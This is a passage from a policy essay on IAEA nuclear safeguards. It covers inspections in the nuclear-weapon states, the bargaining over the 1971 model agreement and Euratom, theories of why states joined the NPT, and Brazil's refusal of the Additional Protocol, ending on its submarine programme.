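- France and Britain reprocess spent fuel for foreign customers, which means separating out the plutonium. Some of the contracts specified that the plutonium must be under IAEA safeguards.
- The United States paid the IAEA to verify that it was diluting highly enriched uranium into low-enriched uranium. It also paid for safeguards on material that it no longer needed for defence.

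Liou explains that when one of the five nuclear-weapon states ships nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state, inspectors can check and seal it more efficiently before it leaves. The IAEA has also used plants in the five states to gain experience with particular processing technologies.

Many of these inspections are therefore for the benefit of others, such as a foreign customer that wants to know its plutonium is safe, or the IAEA when it wants to test a method that it will use in another country. In the American examples, inspectors instead confirmed that a nuclear-weapon state had given up some of its material. That is useful to other governments, but the United States chose which material to offer.

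### What would it cost to inspect everything?

President Clinton proposed a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons in 1993. Soon afterwards, the IAEA calculated internally that applying safeguards to all civilian nuclear activities in the five nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget, Hibbs reports in Arms Control Wonk.

In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States estimated that inspecting all the nuclear material at about 875 locations would take 35,000 person-days a year, more than four times the 8,200 needed for the IAEA's existing work. The locations included sites in India, Pakistan and Israel as well as in the five nuclear-weapon states, so the figure overstates the inspection needed in the five alone. The two estimates can't be compared directly, because one is in money and the other in time, and they cover different material.

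Brookhaven's total averages 40 person-days a year per site, less than the 50 that the model safeguards agreement allows for a single reactor. The total is large because the nuclear-weapon states have so many sites.

Both estimates are about thirty years old, and an updated one could be higher or lower. The IAEA can do more with cameras and automatic instruments than it could in 1996. But China had three power reactors then and has more than fifty now. In 2013, people in Vienna told Hibbs that verifying a ban on producing weapons material might cost about three times the safeguards budget at the time, or possibly more than $300 million a year.

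Neither the IAEA's wealthier members nor developing countries with little nuclear material to inspect wanted a much larger safeguards budget. In June 2013 the Board of Governors failed to agree on a budget for the following year. The IAEA was already relying on extra contributions from a few rich countries, led by the United States, and one governor complained that this reliance threatened the agency's impartiality and independence.

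That complaint would be stronger if the nuclear-weapon states paid for their own inspections, because the inspectors would then depend on money from the governments they were checking. Paying through the IAEA's regular budget avoids this, but then Finland and Brazil would help pay for inspecting American power stations. Hibbs suggests that the IAEA might instead charge each state according to how much verification it needs. The large nuclear powers would then pay the most, but some developing countries would also pay more than they do now, since their safeguards already cost more than they contribute to the IAEA.

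### Would the inspections tell anyone anything?

The main argument against spending this money is that it would buy almost no assurance. If inspectors spent a year at a French fuel factory and accounted for every gram of plutonium, other governments would know that nobody had diverted any from that factory. But they would learn nothing about France's military facilities, where the NPT does not limit how much weapons material France can make.

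If the inspectors found 8 kg missing in Finland, it could be the start of a nuclear weapons programme, and the Board might send the case to the Security Council. The same loss in France would make very little difference to anyone's security, because France already has nearly 300 warheads. This argument relies on the NPT allowing France to have nuclear weapons, and a future treaty may not allow a country to have a dangerous AI system.

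The argument works better against inspecting a few more plants than against inspecting all of them. Hibbs points out that if safeguards covered every peaceful activity in a nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA could give some assurance that civilian material wasn't going into weapons. This would be worth knowing about a state that was enlarging its arsenal while building civilian plants that produce plutonium. But the assurance requires nearly full coverage, which is expensive. Inspecting twenty-two facilities instead of eleven would cost more and still leave most of the civilian industry unchecked.

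A treaty banning the production of weapons material would give inspectors in the nuclear-weapon states a violation to look for, such as making new plutonium for bombs. They would need to monitor enrichment and reprocessing plants most closely, because those plants can produce material for a bomb. Hibbs thinks the value of safeguards in the five states would then be "indisputable".

As early as 1967, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, its deputy director, Adrian Fisher, warned about West German proposals to limit the IAEA to checking Euratom's paperwork. He feared that keeping IAEA inspectors out of the Euratom countries would undercut efforts to ban the production of weapons material. No such ban exists yet, so the prospect of one is mainly a reason to develop inspection methods now and keep the option open. It doesn't justify sending inspectors to every civilian reactor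 in the meantime.

The argument from equity doesn't depend on what the inspectors find. If a Japanese plant has to keep accounts for the IAEA and interrupt its work for inspections, it seems fair that an American competitor should too, even if nobody is interested in the results.

The commercial importance of this is less clear than it was in 1967. The model agreement protects trade secrets, and integrated safeguards have cut the number of routine visits in many countries. French civilian plants also have to admit Euratom's inspectors. The complaint about unequal status has lasted better. More inspections could ease it, but it will be hard to persuade governments to pay for them if everyone knows their only purpose is fairness.

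### Action 30

The parties to the NPT last agreed on a statement about inspections in the nuclear-weapon states at their 2010 review conference. Action 30 of its final document calls for "wider application of safeguards to peaceful nuclear facilities in the nuclear-weapon States". The parties adopted the document by consensus, so all five nuclear-weapon states consented to it.

They gave up very little by doing so. Action 30 calls for the wider safeguards to be applied through the existing voluntary offer agreements, in the most economical way possible and subject to the IAEA's resources. The states therefore keep control of their lists, and the IAEA can still decide it lacks the resources to inspect what is on them. Action 30 also states that comprehensive safeguards and Additional Protocols should apply universally "once the complete elimination of nuclear weapons has been achieved", so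 the five would accept the same inspections as other states only after giving up their nuclear weapons.

Nine years later, in 2019, the IAEA still listed only the eleven facilities in the table above. At a Board meeting in June 2013, one governor cited Action 30 and urged the five to offer more facilities, especially enrichment and reprocessing plants. A ban on producing weapons material would cover these plants first, so the case for his proposal was stronger than the case for more inspections in general. Russia, by contrast, objected in discussions about the future of safeguards to anything that might extend the IAEA's authority in states without comprehensive agreements, including Russia.

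The 2026 conference, like the two before it, ended without a final document, according to *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). Action 30 therefore remains the most recent agreed text.

Many non-nuclear-weapon states want much more than Action 30 gives them. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) reports that in 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards. Indonesia, which has an Additional Protocol and the IAEA's broader conclusion, objected to the exemption of any material or facility from safeguards under such a protocol. Brazil, by contrast, quoted Action 30's final clause to defend its own refusal to sign a protocol.

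Hibbs doubted in 2013 that offering more facilities for inspection would achieve much diplomatically. He thought it might ease the sense of unfairness a little but probably wouldn't persuade reluctant states to support a ban on nuclear tests or on producing weapons material. In his view, most non-nuclear-weapon states cared far more about whether the five would disarm than about whether the IAEA inspected their civilian plants.

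## Why did most states accept the heavier duty?

By 5 March 1971, a year after the NPT took effect, 63 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified it, according to the IAEA's *Ready for negotiation* (1971). They ratified without knowing exactly what inspectors would be able to do, because the committee writing the model safeguards agreement didn't finish until five days later.

Most states had little to lose by accepting the heavier duty. A country without reactors has almost nothing to declare and rarely sees an inspector. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) lists Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco among the countries that ratified quickly. They were at peace with their neighbours and had no major plans for nuclear energy, and joining gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. Verdier thinks some countries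 would have given up the option of nuclear weapons for much less than the treaty offered.

Countries with large nuclear industries had more to lose, and the treaty would have been worth far less without them. West Germany, Italy and Japan were among 33 non-nuclear-weapon states that had signed but not ratified the treaty by March 1971.

### What the industrial countries feared

An inspector who measures everything that enters and leaves a fuel plant learns its capacity and its losses, and perhaps something about how the process works. Competitors would pay for this information. IAEA inspectors came from many countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which both sold nuclear fuel abroad. West Germany was developing gas centrifuges with Britain and the Netherlands, partly to reduce its dependence on American enriched uranium, so it had valuable secrets to protect.

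At an IAEA working group in June 1967, West Germany proposed that inspectors track the flow of nuclear material past a few fixed points rather than inspect the whole plant. Supporters included Japan, Britain and the United States. But American and Canadian delegates recognized that fixed points would restrict where inspectors could go, and that this would matter most in complicated plants.

West Germany and its partners got some of what they wanted into the treaty. The preamble endorses safeguards at "certain strategic points". Article III requires that inspections not hamper economic or technological development, and it lets states negotiate with the IAEA as a group, which suited the members of Euratom.

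West Germany had strong bargaining power because the Soviet Union wanted its signature more than any other state's. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a review published by Maddux and Macdonald (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, quotes a Soviet diplomat who called the treaty "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war.

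### Eighty-two meetings in Vienna

The IAEA's Board set up the Safeguards Committee in April 1970 and opened it to every member. Nearly 50 states took part. The committee met 82 times between June 1970 and 10 March 1971 and settled every difficult point without a vote.

Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, a series of articles by five of the negotiators, describes the negotiating sides from West Germany's perspective. States with little nuclear industry that had already ratified the treaty wanted to finish the negotiations quickly because it set them deadlines. States with large industries had made their ratification conditional on satisfactory terms. Countries that hadn't signed the treaty mainly wanted to avoid paying for its inspections, and some developing countries that had joined agreed with them.

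The industrial countries won most of the model agreement's limits, including the rule that routine inspections could cover only strategic points. If one step in a process was especially secret, the state could ask for a separate accounting area around it, so that inspectors would measure what went in and out without studying the machinery inside. The IAEA also had to keep any commercial secrets it learned confidential.

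The ceilings on inspection time came from the same bargaining. Myron Kratzer, an American negotiator who wrote in the same series as Ungerer, attributed them to a widespread wish to define the pattern and length of routine inspections more precisely. The IAEA could combine the allowances for all of a state's plants in the same class, so it had some freedom to decide how to divide the time among them.

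Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company wanted the IAEA to rely heavily on each country's own accounting system. He compared the alternative to "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder" and doubted that human inspectors were always the most reliable source of information. The committee gave national systems a large role but kept the IAEA's right to check their figures with its own measurements. Kratzer thought that right essential, since without it the IAEA would have had to take the inspected state's word for its figures.

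The committee also made concessions to poorer countries. It limited their share of the cost of safeguards, and it started full safeguards late enough in the production process to spare countries that only mined uranium. Peter Kelly, the British negotiator, recalled that the delegates finished by singing a "Safeguards' Song" in the lounge, with the chorus "We Agree!"

Ungerer wrote that a failure in the committee would have impeded or even prevented ratification in a number of countries. He was defending a deal he had helped negotiate, but West Germany's conduct supports him, since it didn't ratify until its terms were settled. He also thought the deal had removed most of the industrial countries' fears of commercial discrimination. He wrote that the remaining fears would disappear once safeguards also covered civilian material in the nuclear-weapon states, as Johnson's pledge and a similar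 British offer seemed to promise.

Imai was less comfortable. He regretted that the committee had run short of time to discuss how often inspectors should visit, and he noticed that delegates sometimes disagreed about the meaning of what they had just written. Much would depend on the detailed arrangements each state later made with the IAEA.

Twenty years later, these concessions hindered inspectors in Iraq. The limit that protected German companies' commercial secrets also kept inspectors out of most of Tuwaitha, the research centre there. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, accepts that the limits on safeguards may have been necessary to win international support, but says they left weaknesses that states still exploit.

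### The Euratom agreement

The model agreement left Euratom's position unsettled. Euratom's members had handed important powers over safeguards to the European Community, so West Germany couldn't simply sign the standard text. It also didn't want two sets of inspectors doing the same work in its plants.

Euratom, the IAEA and Euratom's non-nuclear members signed a joint agreement in April 1973. It covered seven member states: Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands (European Commission, 1979). Euratom collects the operators' accounts and reports to the IAEA on their behalf. Euratom also carries out inspections, and IAEA inspectors verify the results by observing its team at work where possible, though they can still take their own measurements.

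This removed much of the original grievance. A West German company would mostly deal with inspectors it already knew, from an organisation in which its own government had a say. Its French competitors had to admit Euratom's inspectors too.

But it created a new grievance for countries outside Euratom. Ungerer recalled that industrial countries without a regional inspectorate wanted the same treatment as those with one. Japan wanted this most, and Imai had written that "complete equality of treatment has to be assured". Japan's agreement with the IAEA later gave its national inspectorate a comparable role, provided the inspectorate was as independent and effective as Euratom's.

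West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the NPT together in May 1975, two years after they signed the Euratom agreement. Japan followed in June 1976. Safeguards don't explain the whole delay, because each government also had to get the treaty through its parliament, and some members of Japan's ruling party disliked giving up the nuclear option for good. Still, these countries waited for acceptable inspections, as they had said they would.

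West Germany and Japan obtained lighter and more predictable inspections, but none of this bargaining touched the line between the two classes of state.

### Rivals and neighbours

Better terms help explain when the industrial countries ratified, but not why a country would renounce nuclear weapons while five others kept theirs.

Verdier models the treaty as a contract between the nuclear powers and all other states. In the model, two rival states each decide whether to build nuclear weapons. If only one builds them, it gains *z* in influence and the other loses *z*. Building them costs *c*. The nuclear powers offer each state a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out.

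If the rival has joined and disarmed, a state gets *a* by joining and complying, or *z − c − d* by staying out and arming. If the rival has stayed out and armed, it gets *a − z* by joining, or *−c − d* by staying out. Both comparisons lead to the same condition for joining:

**a + d ≥ z − c**

A state joins if the treaty's rewards and penalties together are worth at least as much as its net gain from arming. Suppose weapons cost 3 to build and the standard rewards and penalties add up to 4. If a state's rivalry makes weapons worth 5 to it, it would gain only 2 by arming, so it joins. If weapons are worth 10 to it, it would gain 7, so the superpowers have to add another 3, perhaps by promising to defend it. If weapons are worth 30 to it, they would have to add another 23, and they may decide that keeping the state unarmed isn't worth that much.

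Verdier sorts countries into three groups. Some joined for what the treaty offered, others needed a separate deal with a superpower, and a few stayed out and faced sanctions. He also finds in membership data that these costs and incentives are statistically related to states' decisions to join.

In the model, however, the gain from arming is *z − c* whether or not the rival is armed, so a state would want a bomb just as much even if inspectors could prove that its rival had none. Assurance about neighbours, often given as a main reason to accept inspections, would have no effect.

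Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, seems to have thought differently. In 1963 he told the United States that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons quickly and had no desire to do so, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. A government that reasons this way has reason to accept inspectors at home in order to get them into West Germany. Erlander's words fit this simpler explanation at least as well as they fit Verdier's account, in which the treaty's own incentives persuaded Sweden.

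Mexico's choice supports the same conclusion. In September 1968, before the NPT took effect, Mexico brought into force an agreement that put its whole nuclear industry under IAEA safeguards. It did so under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American countries had drawn up after the Cuban missile crisis to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. No Latin American state had a privileged position under that treaty. Mexico was willing to accept full inspection in a bargain where its neighbours would accept it too.

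### Protection from a superpower

Many of the countries best able to build a bomb already had a nuclear-armed ally. Verdier compares Norway, which gave up the idea of having its own nuclear weapons once it was in NATO, with neutral Sweden, which by his account continued a weapons programme until 1972. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and American troops were stationed there to defend it. By 1968 it had less to give up under the NPT than the treaty's wording suggests.

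Protectors could also make threats. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor that South Korea was building. The United States also promised to keep its forces in the country, and South Korea gave up the plant. Verdier describes similar American pressure on Taiwan in 1975–76.

This explanation accounts well for why states renounced nuclear weapons, but poorly for why they accepted inspectors. West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, all NATO members, ratified the NPT seven years after it opened for signature, although Verdier writes that NATO members, with few exceptions, were ready to sign and ratify it when it was offered to them. American protection had made a West German bomb unnecessary, but it hadn't eased West German companies' concerns about inspectors.

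### Access to nuclear technology

Article IV offered peaceful nuclear cooperation as a reward for joining, but in the treaty's early years a country could get much of this without joining. Article III's restriction on exports covered only the material being supplied or processed, so a buyer outside the treaty could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and keep them out of its other nuclear facilities.

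Verdier argues that the United States and the Soviet Union closed this gap by demanding safeguards on a customer's whole nuclear industry, and that they could do so because they had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977. Other suppliers still sold on easier terms. In June 1975, weeks after ratifying the NPT, West Germany agreed to sell power reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, which was not a party to the treaty. According to Fischer's history of the IAEA, the main group of suppliers began to require comprehensive safeguards as a condition of sale in the years after the 1991 Gulf War.

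Countries inside the treaty found that membership didn't guarantee their nuclear supplies. A 1978 American law required the United States to seek to renegotiate almost all its nuclear cooperation agreements. Yugoslavia, which had joined the NPT in 1970 and was building an American reactor at Krško, sent five or six federal ministers and ambassadors to the IAEA to denounce the new demands. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, raised the matter with Vice-President Walter Mondale, without success.

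Access to technology therefore explains less than Article IV suggests. It probably mattered most to countries that depended on American fuel, such as Japan, West Germany and South Korea. But these countries also depended on American protection, so their decisions can't show which dependence mattered more.

### The promise of disarmament

Every party received the same promise of disarmament under Article VI. That promise can explain why Japan joined and India refused only if the two governments valued disarmament differently or only one of them believed the promise. Verdier leaves disarmament out of his model but acknowledges that the superpowers' failure to deliver it has been a sticking point at every review conference.

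Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and it wanted to build a bomb. That the other members stayed isn't good evidence that they never cared about the disarmament promise in Article VI, because even a disappointed government would alarm its neighbours and risk its supply of nuclear fuel by leaving. The promise may have mattered most at home, where it let a government tell its parliament that the country was accepting a temporary arrangement and not permanent second-class status.

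### Bargain or cartel?

The reasons discussed so far belong to two broad accounts of the NPT. In one, the treaty is a "grand bargain" in which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and got something in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) takes this view, arguing that nobody could force these states to give up that right, so the rules had to meet their core interests. In the other, the treaty is a cartel through which the superpowers imposed an unequal system on weaker states.

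Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied willingly. A few wanted weapons whatever the consequences, and the superpowers had to coerce them. Coercion couldn't have worked against everybody, they argue, because "this enforcement is only affordable if most states voluntarily comply under a grand bargain."

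Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' cooperation "collusion" because the two reached their understanding in private and sometimes disguised it. Neither superpower could easily enforce the rules alone. If the United States had punished an ally for seeking a bomb, the Soviet Union might have offered that ally support, so each needed to know that the other would hold back. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed a non-proliferation treaty through in the 1950s, but that each still saw advantages in letting some of its friends acquire nuclear weapons. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China became much less obedient allies once they were on the way to having their own weapons.

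Nuti isn't persuaded by that last step. He thinks the Soviet Union worried about Germany all along, and that the superpowers came together because each could now destroy the other and both needed to stabilise Europe. He disputes why the superpowers colluded, but accepts that they did and that they pressed other countries to join.

If the superpowers were running a cartel, they didn't press every state equally and made large exceptions for their friends. Nuti notes that the Soviet Union didn't criticise India's nuclear test in 1974, partly because a nuclear India could be useful against China. The United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, and settled for understandings that they wouldn't test or openly declare them.

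Single cases can't do much to test Coe and Vaynman's theory, because it allows for both states that joined freely, as part of the bargain, and states that joined under pressure from the cartel. The theory also makes a more demanding prediction about which states the superpowers punished and how. Coe and Vaynman report support for that prediction in a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply. But the theory doesn't settle why most states joined willingly, which leaves a lot of room for the other explanations.

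### India's refusal

India demanded controls on every party and also objected to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers at the time hoped to use them to dig canals and harbours. The NPT allowed only the five nuclear-weapon states to carry them out, although Article V promised to share the benefits with everybody else.

The treaty did treat states unequally, but West Germany and Japan had complained about that too, and they joined. India's security situation was different because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. The NPT recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state, so inspectors could never have assured India that the neighbour it feared most had no nuclear weapons. In 1967 India also sought a guarantee against nuclear attack from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but got nothing it considered reliable.

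India therefore had reasons of both principle and security to refuse the treaty, and either its commitment to equality or its concern about China would have been enough. Its speeches concentrated on equality, but that doesn't show which reason mattered more, because a government can denounce discrimination in public more easily than it can admit to fear.

Refusing had modest consequences at first. On 18 May 1974, India exploded its first device, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that was not under IAEA safeguards and that the agency's inspectors had no right to visit. Dimitri Perricos, one of two IAEA inspectors visiting the country at the time, learned of the test from the newspapers, as Reyes (2024) recounts in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*. Canada and later the United States cut back their nuclear cooperation, but India still didn't join the treaty. In 2008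 the supplier countries exempted India from their rule on comprehensive safeguards, so it regained much of the trade without joining.

### The states that joined late

South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all had serious nuclear programmes and stayed out of the NPT for more than twenty years before joining. An explanation that accounts for both their refusal and their change of mind would be more convincing than one that fits only the states that joined early.

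| State | Joined the NPT | What had changed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1991 | It had dismantled its nuclear weapons; Cuban troops had left Angola; white minority rule was coming to an end |
| Argentina | 1995 | Civilian rule had returned; Argentina and Brazil had begun to inspect each other's nuclear material |
| Brazil | 1998 | The same changes had taken place; Argentina had joined the NPT |

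South Africa is almost no help in separating the explanations, because it gained several good reasons to join at about the same time. Within about three years, the military threat its government had feared disappeared, and the government began negotiating an end to its own rule and set out to end the country's international isolation. The Cold War was also ending, and the American and Soviet arsenals had started to shrink, so even the promise of disarmament looked more believable than it had for decades.

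Argentina and Brazil are slightly more informative cases because they changed in stages. Until the late 1980s both claimed that the Treaty of Tlatelolco allowed them to make peaceful nuclear explosives, a reading that Fischer says nearly every other Latin American state rejected. Then they opened their programmes to each other through ABACC, their joint inspection agency, and accepted comprehensive IAEA safeguards. They became full parties to Tlatelolco in 1994 and later joined the NPT. Each state gained assurance about its neighbour first, which is what we would expect if that assurance was an important reason for accepting inspectors.

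Pressure from suppliers also fits the timing, since the new export rule arrived in the same years, but it can't easily explain why Brazil took the last step of joining the NPT in 1998. Fischer notes that by the end of 1995 the rule affected only India, Israel and Pakistan, because the other likely buyers belonged to either the NPT or Tlatelolco. Brazil could therefore already import what it needed without joining the NPT.

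Brazil also fits poorly with Verdier's emphasis on local rivalry. Debs and Monteiro (2016) open *Nuclear Politics* with a remark by Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." His view doesn't prove what the armed forces wanted, particularly as they were secretly working on enrichment at the time. But Brazil never had a neighbour with a nuclear arsenal, and it refused the NPT for thirty years. India's refusal can't show whether unequal status alone would have kept it out. Brazil's comes closer to showing this, because Brazil accepted inspectors under a comprehensive safeguards agreement that took effect in 1994 but didn't join the treaty for another four years.

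## Why does Brazil refuse the Additional Protocol?

Brazil joined the NPT on 18 September 1998, sixteen months after the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, and has never signed a protocol of its own. Few other states without one have as much nuclear activity to inspect. Brazil mines uranium, enriches it and makes it into reactor fuel, and its navy plans to power a submarine with it.

Brazil accepts nuclear inspections in general. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to that year's review conference, it listed 25 nuclear facilities, all under comprehensive safeguards, and reported about 60 inspections a year. Three of the facilities, an enrichment laboratory, a pilot enrichment plant and a conversion plant, are at military sites. In a 2022 working paper, Brazil described its navy's nuclear facilities as the only military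 ones in the world under IAEA safeguards.

The inspectors work under the Quadripartite Agreement, which Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991. It took effect in March 1994 and serves the same purpose in the two countries as the model safeguards agreement does elsewhere. Brazil's constitution also bans any nuclear activity that isn't peaceful.

### Inspection by the neighbours

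Argentina and Brazil founded ABACC in July 1991 so that each could check the other. Nationals of each country inspect the other's nuclear plants.

When a cylinder of uranium arrives at a Brazilian fuel plant, the operator records it in the plant's books and reports it to the National Nuclear Energy Commission, which accounts for all the nuclear material in the country. The commission reports it to ABACC, which keeps common accounts for Brazil and Argentina and passes the figures to the IAEA. An Argentine inspector working for ABACC can then visit the plant, compare the books with the reports and weigh the cylinder. IAEA inspectors check the same material, often on the same visit, and draw their own conclusion.

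The visiting inspectors know the technology, and their government would want to hear about anything suspicious. In theory the two governments could agree to inspect each other leniently, which is a good reason for the IAEA to inspect too. Neither member of ABACC has nuclear weapons, and both have the same obligations, so Brazil's complaint about the NPT doesn't apply between them.

The arrangement grew out of an unusual relationship between Brazil and Argentina. Duarte (2017), a Brazilian diplomat, denies in *The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts* that the two countries ever raced each other to a bomb. He thinks their quarrel over rivers flowing from Brazil into Argentina was potentially more dangerous. After settling it, they cooperated more closely, partly to get around the barriers the NPT's supporters put in their way. Each told the other that it had mastered the nuclear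 fuel cycle before announcing this in public. Duarte doubts that countries elsewhere could easily copy the arrangement.

### The screens at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende to make fuel for its power stations. In April a dispute broke out because Brazil wouldn't let IAEA inspectors see all the plant's components. It had put screens around the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and said it was protecting industrial secrets.

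An expert can learn a lot from seeing a centrifuge. Its length and diameter, for example, give clues to how well it performs. Inspectors are more interested in how the machines are connected, because a plant built to make reactor fuel can make bomb material if somebody rearranges the pipes. They also need to know that nobody is feeding in unrecorded uranium. They can check much of this by weighing the cylinders that go in and out and by testing samples, but they couldn't be sure if a screen hid the pipes as well as the machines.

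The timing made the dispute worse. The Wilson Center's *Brazil's Ambassador Discusses Nonproliferation* (2004) explains that the Bush administration was trying to limit the spread of enrichment technology and get more countries to adopt the Additional Protocol. Brazil had already turned down American suggestions that it sign one.

Roberto Abdenur, Brazil's new ambassador in Washington, tried to ease tensions in a talk on 14 May. He said that Brazil had never said it would not sign a protocol and was reviewing the idea carefully. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections*, he called the model protocol "good, but not a one-size-fits-all agreement". He also wanted other governments to acknowledge that Brazil was a special case because it had ended its own nuclear weapons programme. He said that Brazil accepted safeguards at the Resende plant and that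 the argument was over how to carry them out.

The two sides reached a compromise later that year. Inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections leading to and from the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves. The plant began operating in 2006.

The Resende dispute was over the ordinary safeguards that Brazil had already accepted, although it often comes up in arguments about the Protocol. Brazil's demand resembled those of West Germany and other industrial countries around 1970. Complete disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states could not have satisfied that demand, because Brazil would still have had a centrifuge design to protect.

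### Disarmament first

Brazil's position hardened four years later. Its National Defence Strategy of 18 December 2008 ruled out any additions to the NPT that would widen the treaty's restrictions "without the nuclear powers having made any progress" on their own disarmament, in Duarte's English version. Brazil again told the 2015 review conference that it would accept further safeguards commitments only after the nuclear-weapon states had made progress towards disarming.

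Brazil argues that the NPT was a bargain that only the states without nuclear weapons have kept. Its Congress approved membership in 1998 on the understanding that the nuclear-weapon states would take effective measures to end the arms race and eliminate their weapons. Brazil told the 2015 conference that eliminating nuclear arsenals was the only way to correct the "built-in asymmetry" between the treaty's members. That asymmetry grows if states that have already given up nuclear weapons keep accepting new duties while the five nuclear-weapon states make no progress on disarmament.

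The strategy's condition, "any progress", has no threshold. In 2015 Brazil listed reductions in nuclear arsenals among the "worthy initiatives" since the Cold War, but it also said that meaningful progress had been elusive and that more than 16,000 weapons remained. Brazil can therefore decide for itself when the nuclear powers have done enough. That flexibility helps Brazil, but it makes the condition a poor bargaining tool, because the American and Russian governments can't know how many warheads they would have to cut before Brazil signed.

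Brazil's refusal probably couldn't bring about much disarmament, because the nuclear-weapon states would like Brazil to sign but size their arsenals against each other. By refusing, Brazil also withholds assurance from other non-nuclear-weapon states, which have kept their promises and have an interest in knowing what Brazil is doing.

Brazil has kept disarmament at the centre of its case. Brazil (2026) told that year's review conference that the "central test" of any such meeting was the parties' willingness to advance their disarmament commitments.

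### A voluntary agreement

In a separate statement on 5 May, Brazil (2026) argued that Article III requires comprehensive safeguards, while additional protocols are "voluntary, sovereign instruments" that other states may not make a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. It cited resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference and the final document of the 2010 NPT Review Conference in support.

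Australia and others argue that international practice has made the Protocol part of the NPT's standard for safeguards, but the text better supports Brazil's view that it is voluntary. The Protocol came almost thirty years after the treaty, and the parties agreed by consensus in 2010 that each state could decide for itself. But that freedom doesn't explain Brazil's refusal, because other states with comprehensive safeguards had it too, and most of them have brought a protocol into force.

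Brazil's legal point, that the protocol is voluntary, is a defence against pressure to sign it. If suppliers insist on a protocol before they sell equipment, or the IAEA treats states without one as suspect, a voluntary agreement starts to look compulsory. Brazil would then have accepted a new duty without negotiating anything in return.

### Does ABACC make the Protocol unnecessary?

Brazil also told the 2026 conference that efforts to strengthen safeguards must take account of arrangements that "already provide credible assurances", meaning the joint work of ABACC and the IAEA. In its 2022 working paper, Brazil said that it and Argentina are among the countries that receive the most inspections.

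This argument has a large gap. ABACC and the IAEA both check the material that Brazil has declared, and Brazil's 2015 report accurately says that each agency independently concluded that all *declared* nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. Their agreement makes that conclusion more convincing, but neither agency has looked for undeclared material, which is what the Protocol is for.

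ABACC may help indirectly. Argentine specialists who have worked in Brazil's plants for decades would be better placed than most outsiders to notice people or equipment missing from the declared industry. But this knowledge is informal, and Argentina can't easily turn it into a finding that reassures other countries.

In the late 1970s Brazil's armed forces began a nuclear programme outside the civilian one, later known as the "parallel" programme. President José Sarney revealed in 1987 that it had developed centrifuges, and President Fernando Collor de Mello announced in 1990 that Brazil would do no research on nuclear explosives. Brazil points out that it has never developed nuclear weapons and that inspectors have never found a diversion. Even if both claims are true, other governments could still want inspectors to have the wider access that the Additional Protocol provides, which might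 have revealed the parallel programme earlier.

### Secrets and self-reliance

Brazil told the 2015 conference that it had developed enrichment technology by itself and would exercise its right to protect commercial and proprietary information. The Protocol would expose more of this technology than the existing agreement does. Brazil would have to declare factories that make centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material, and inspectors could ask to enter buildings at short notice.

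The Protocol lets a state cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes, so Brazil could seek the kind of compromise for its workshops that it reached at Resende. But it would have to negotiate again over what to hide for every visit. Giving inspectors a list of factories and research projects would also reveal some information, even if they never visited.

Brazil's reasons for protecting its enrichment technology are also more than commercial. The Resende plant supplies Brazilian power stations, and its centrifuge technology came from the navy's Aramar centre in the state of São Paulo. Brazil developed this technology after a disappointing attempt to buy it from abroad. American opposition and a shortage of money held up its 1975 deal with West Germany, delaying even the first two of eight planned reactors. Duarte describes a view of national security that treats access to advanced technology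 as a matter of development and survival. A government with this view won't give up control over information just because the information has little market value.

### The submarine

Outside analysts often suggest that Brazil also refuses in order to protect its navy's nuclear submarine program. The submarine, which Brazil has wanted since 1979, would carry conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium in its reactor.

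The NPT allows this, but no non-nuclear-weapon state has done it yet. A nuclear submarine can stay at sea for months with its fuel inside, so a state could tell inspectors that uranium was on board when some of it was elsewhere. WorldECR (2022) describes this as a significant proliferation challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil's Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* notes that writers on the subject usually treat Brazil as a core test case.

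Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement replaces ordinary safeguards with "special procedures" while nuclear material is in use for propulsion. Brazil has to confirm that this use doesn't break any earlier promise and that the material won't go into nuclear explosives. The 1991 agreement between Brazil and Argentina classes naval propulsion as a peaceful use, which also makes a warship's reactor compatible with Brazil's constitution.

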